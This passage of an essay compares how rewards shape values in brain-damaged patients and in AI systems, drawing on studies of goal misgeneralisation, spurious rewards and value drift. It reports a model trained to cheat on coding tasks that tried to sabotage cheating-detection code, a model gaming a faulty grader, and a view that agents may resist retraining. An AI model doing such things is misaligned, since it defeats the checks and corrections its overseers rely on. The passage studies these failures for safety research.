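He has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. That is plausible for children, who love their friends long before they hear of a reward system. But a language model has already learned from text that includes discussion of AI systems that seek reward, so it may have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen from the start. Critics add that a simple training rule can produce an agent that plans ahead to get reward. The rule's simplicity therefore doesn't show what the trained agent will pursue.

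In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give reward a larger role. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text. Such an agent would keep learning for months or years from measurable results in the world. A health assistant, for instance, might learn from how well its user sleeps. In lecture slides, Sutton describes reward as a way of stating goals in terms of experience. He also quotes a 2021 paper he wrote with Silver and two colleagues, which proposes that intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

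On this view, an agent that lost its reward would have lost the definition of its goal. It might act on its old estimates for a while, but as it kept learning, nothing would steer it back towards them. Silver and Sutton appeal to the way healthy people and animals learn throughout their lives. Patients are harder to reconcile with this view, because someone whose goal was to maximise reward should not care which activity supplied it. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus had an almost unlimited supply of pleasure, but she begged people to limit her access to it.

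Steven Byrnes, who writes about how a brain-like AI might work, also expects systems that never stop learning, and he raises this as a concern in his writing from 2025 and 2026. In his account of the brain, an innate part supplies rewards, a learned part forms desires, and the rewards keep reshaping those desires throughout life. He cites addiction, where a drug creates a new desire, and psychopathy, which he attributes to weak or missing social rewards that lead most people to care about others. If such a system kept learning while its reward read as zero, its desires should fade as it acted on them. If the reward was badly designed, even desires that began well should come to match what it rewards.

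The gambling that dopamine agonists cause is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that a changed reward signal can create strong new desires in an adult. But the woman's reaction to her interest in vacuum cleaners, which she found bizarre, is evidence that new desires don't automatically displace what a person already endorses. Her reaction can still fit his theory, since social rewards may have taught her to disapprove of the urge, but Byrnes would then need to explain how long her disapproval would last if she kept taking the drug.

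These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different kinds of AI systems. Turner limits his 2022 essay to policy-gradient methods, and a model trained that way and then frozen will keep its dispositions whichever view is right. The two disagree about agents that keep learning after release. Turner expects an intelligent agent to protect its existing values from retraining, whereas Byrnes expects reward to keep shaping the agent's values unless the agent finds a way to stop it.

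### Goals that part from the reward

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published what became the standard demonstration that an agent can keep pursuing a goal after that goal stops leading to reward. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

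The agents were not learning during the test, so they could not learn that reaching the right-hand end no longer earned a reward. They kept heading there because their weights were fixed. It is more interesting that the goal that persisted was "get to the end" rather than "get the coin". Both had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the rewards could not determine which one the agents learned. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agents became much less likely to head for the end instead of the coin.

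The CoinRun result is hard to reconcile with Wentworth and Lorell's idea that an agent's values are whatever gives the most compact description of its rewards. "Keep going right" and "find the small yellow object" describe the CoinRun rewards equally well, yet the agents ended up pursuing the first. Something besides the rewards must have determined this, perhaps that the first goal is easier for a network to learn.

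An Anthropic study published in November 2025 found a similar gap in a language model. The researchers gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it on real training tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage cheating-detection code 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

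Both versions rewarded the same cheating. They differed in what cheating meant in context, and the model could only have learned that from text. A rough human parallel is bluffing in poker, which doesn't make people liars elsewhere, because they know the game allows it. The study is good evidence that a reward's effect on broader dispositions depends on what the learner already associates with the rewarded act.

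### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Unlike zero reward, random reward still changes the model, because some answers in a group earn more than others by luck. But if the model learned mathematics from the content of the reward, random rewards should not have improved its score.

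Shao and colleagues think the training amplified something the model already did. Before training, it worked through 65 per cent of problems by writing out computer code that it could not run. Afterwards it did so more than 90 per cent of the time, and this habit tended to give right answers. They attribute the amplification to "clipping", a limit on how much each update can change a probability. *DAPO* calculates that, with a typical limit of 20 per cent, an action with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while the ceiling for one with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Rewards given by chance can therefore strengthen common habits more than rare ones. Models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often didn't improve.

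Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer another explanation, that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, published after the Qwen model, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's internal workings and also concluded that training with spurious rewards activates memorised shortcuts.

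Memorisation probably explains much of the Qwen result, but it can't explain all of it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems to compare two saved copies of OLMo 2. One was from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the other was from shortly after the model began training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. They trained each copy 16 times, using the same answers and the same random rewards for both. When the earlier copy had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later copy gained 4.5. When the later copy had written them, the earlier copy gained 2.9 and the later copy 13.7.

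Individual runs varied enormously around the averages. In its luckiest run, the later copy went from 13.5 to 80 per cent, while other runs gained little, as one would expect when what training reinforces depends on chance. Comparing the copies is more informative than any single score, because the same rewards for the same answers had different effects on learners that differed. Much earlier in pretraining, even rewarding correct answers produced little improvement.

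Anderson's two patients with prefrontal damage from infancy fit the same general pattern, since they gained little lasting benefit from an ordinary upbringing. In both cases, a record of the rewards alone would poorly predict what the learner became. The comparison is limited to that point because arithmetic is a skill rather than something a person cares about.

Rewards that are wrong in a consistent way do far more harm than random ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic grading. If the grader wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of good ones, the useful part of the signal shrinks by a factor of

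J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 40 per cent of rewards flipped in each direction, J is 0.2, so only a fifth of the signal is left. Under roughly these conditions, one model in the review still improved from about 5 to 72 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 76 per cent with accurate rewards. Another model collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, so tolerance varies between models. But when a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", a model found that it could earn the reward every time by using the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate grader.

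### Where a language model's stated values come from

The experiments on mathematics do not show how a model comes to favour one side of a moral or political question. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked this through the later stages of training in *Value Drifts*. They asked four models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

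After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning that involves no reward. This stage had the largest effect on the models' positions. When one model imitated a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When it imitated a synthetic collection of tasks, supportive answers became more likely. In each case, the model moved towards the most common position in the examples it copied. Of the relevant examples, 72 per cent were neutral in the first collection and 67 per cent were supportive in the second.

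The next stage trains the model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In one common version, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage rarely changed the models' positions. That is somewhat too strong, because support on climate change rose by 0.20 in their results for the version that uses reward. They point out that the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in position, so the reward contained little information about values.

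Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset in which each pair of answers took opposite sides. Training with reward still barely moved the model on immigration. Support changed by 0.00 when they favoured supportive answers and by −0.02 when they favoured opposed ones. A method that learns from the pairs directly, without a separate reward, shifted the model 0.53 towards support. The reward method penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. So reward can change a model's stated positions, but in ordinary practice imitation has usually already set them. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

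A model's stance on immigration is weak evidence that it holds a value, because it may only have learned what kind of answer to give. The study also began after pretraining, which may have limited what the later training stages could do. Even so, the study counts against the origin claim for language models, at least if "reward" means the signal used in reinforcement learning, because it shows that a model can acquire stable, value-like positions without that signal.

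Imitation also has a teaching signal, since training reduces the error in the model's predictions. But that signal measures how well the model predicted the next piece of text, not whether an event was better or worse for the agent. Calling it reward would make the origin claim true of anything that learns.

### Disabling "value neurons"

The nearest equivalent to a brain lesion comes from *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026). The paper describes two sets of units inside language models: "value neurons", whose activity predicts whether the model will answer a problem correctly, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks prediction errors as the model reasons.

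Setting 1 per cent of the units in a single layer to zero, when those units were value neurons, cut a model's MATH-500 score from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent across four layers. Disabling the same number of random units left the score at 74.6. Disabling value neurons in an early layer also stopped later dopamine neurons from tracking prediction errors. Factual recall changed much less, but it was tested in only one layer, where disabling value neurons raised the score on one set of questions and lowered it on another, each by 3 or 4 points.

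The many steps in a mathematical solution could explain this result more simply than the model losing its drive to solve problems while keeping its knowledge, like an apathetic patient. If the damage added a 2 per cent chance of error to each step, it would hardly affect one-step questions, but only 36 per cent of 50-step solutions would escape such an error. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen units may simply have unusually large activity. In one of the four layers, disabling units chosen by a standard measure of importance, without reference to reward, also lowered the score by 27 points.

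The "value" in value neurons is also an estimate of success, not of how much anything matters. A surgeon can estimate an operation's odds of success without operating because of that estimate. The dopamine-deficient mice gave clearer evidence because researchers could restore the dopamine and see a hidden preference appear. A comparable test would disable the value neurons in a model with a strong, well-measured preference between two tasks, check whether its choices and stated reasons change together, and then switch the neurons back on.

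### Where the comparison with patients breaks down

Pretraining has no counterpart in the human cases. Before a language model receives any reward, it learns from more text than anyone could read, including many descriptions of what people care about and why. Children also learn a great deal by watching and listening, but they experience rewards the whole time. Kim, who came to protect her health without ever feeling pain on her skin, is perhaps the closest case, but she could still feel fear and take comfort from her parents.

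Brains also keep learning, so a patient's old interests that last for years have lasted through experience that could have changed them. That makes their persistence informative. A frozen model doesn't learn, so the persistence of its dispositions isn't informative in the same way. If a company kept training the model with every reward at zero, the result would depend on the training method, judging by the arithmetic. With a group-relative baseline, the model should show little lasting change. With a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour, it should gradually return to that behaviour. In a system that stores a value estimate for each situation and keeps updating it, the estimates should fade.

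In people, dopamine helps to drive action as well as learning, which is why a drug could make KD active again. The reward in a training program only changes the weights, which then produce behaviour whether or not there is any more reward. Apathy, the most visible effect of losing dopamine, is therefore no reason to expect that an AI system would slow down or stop when its rewards ended.

Patients' statements about what they care about are also better evidence than a model's. A patient's detailed account of regret is some evidence of what they value, but a language model can produce a similar account because it learned from people who wrote such things. A model's statements are stronger evidence if they predict its choices in situations unlike its training, and researchers can test this far more thoroughly in a model than in a patient.

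### Which inferences carry over

The safest inference from patients to AI is that whatever produces a value need not sustain it or be the thing valued. In the medical cases, learned preferences can outlast much of the reward signalling that produced them. A model with frozen weights is a simpler example, since it acts on what it learned in training without receiving any reward. The argument that an AI system must pursue reward because reward shaped it therefore needs a further premise about how that system learned.

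Distorted rewards also seem more worrying than missing ones. Patients who lose dopamine tend to do less of what they used to do, while some patients on dopamine agonists start doing new and ruinous things. The grading experiments show the same pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, but when errors are exploitable, exploiting them comes to dominate the model's behaviour. The mechanisms differ, but both patterns arise because learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, even by mistake.

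The persistence of human values is no reason to expect AI systems to keep good ones, because values can persist whether they are good or bad. Rose R. woke with the interests she had in 1926, and the CoinRun agents kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. If training gives a model a slightly wrong goal, fixed weights will preserve that goal just as well as they would the right one.

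The patients also don't show that an AI system will need a steady supply of reward to stay as its makers intended. That could be true of the systems Silver and Sutton describe, which would keep learning from reward while in use. For those systems, the slow fading in Darvas's mice and the new compulsions in patients taking dopamine agonists are relevant warnings, since a failed sensor or a badly chosen measure could gradually retrain the agent. Engineers can reduce that risk in ways doctors can't, by pausing learning when the reward looks wrong or by restoring an earlier copy of the weights.
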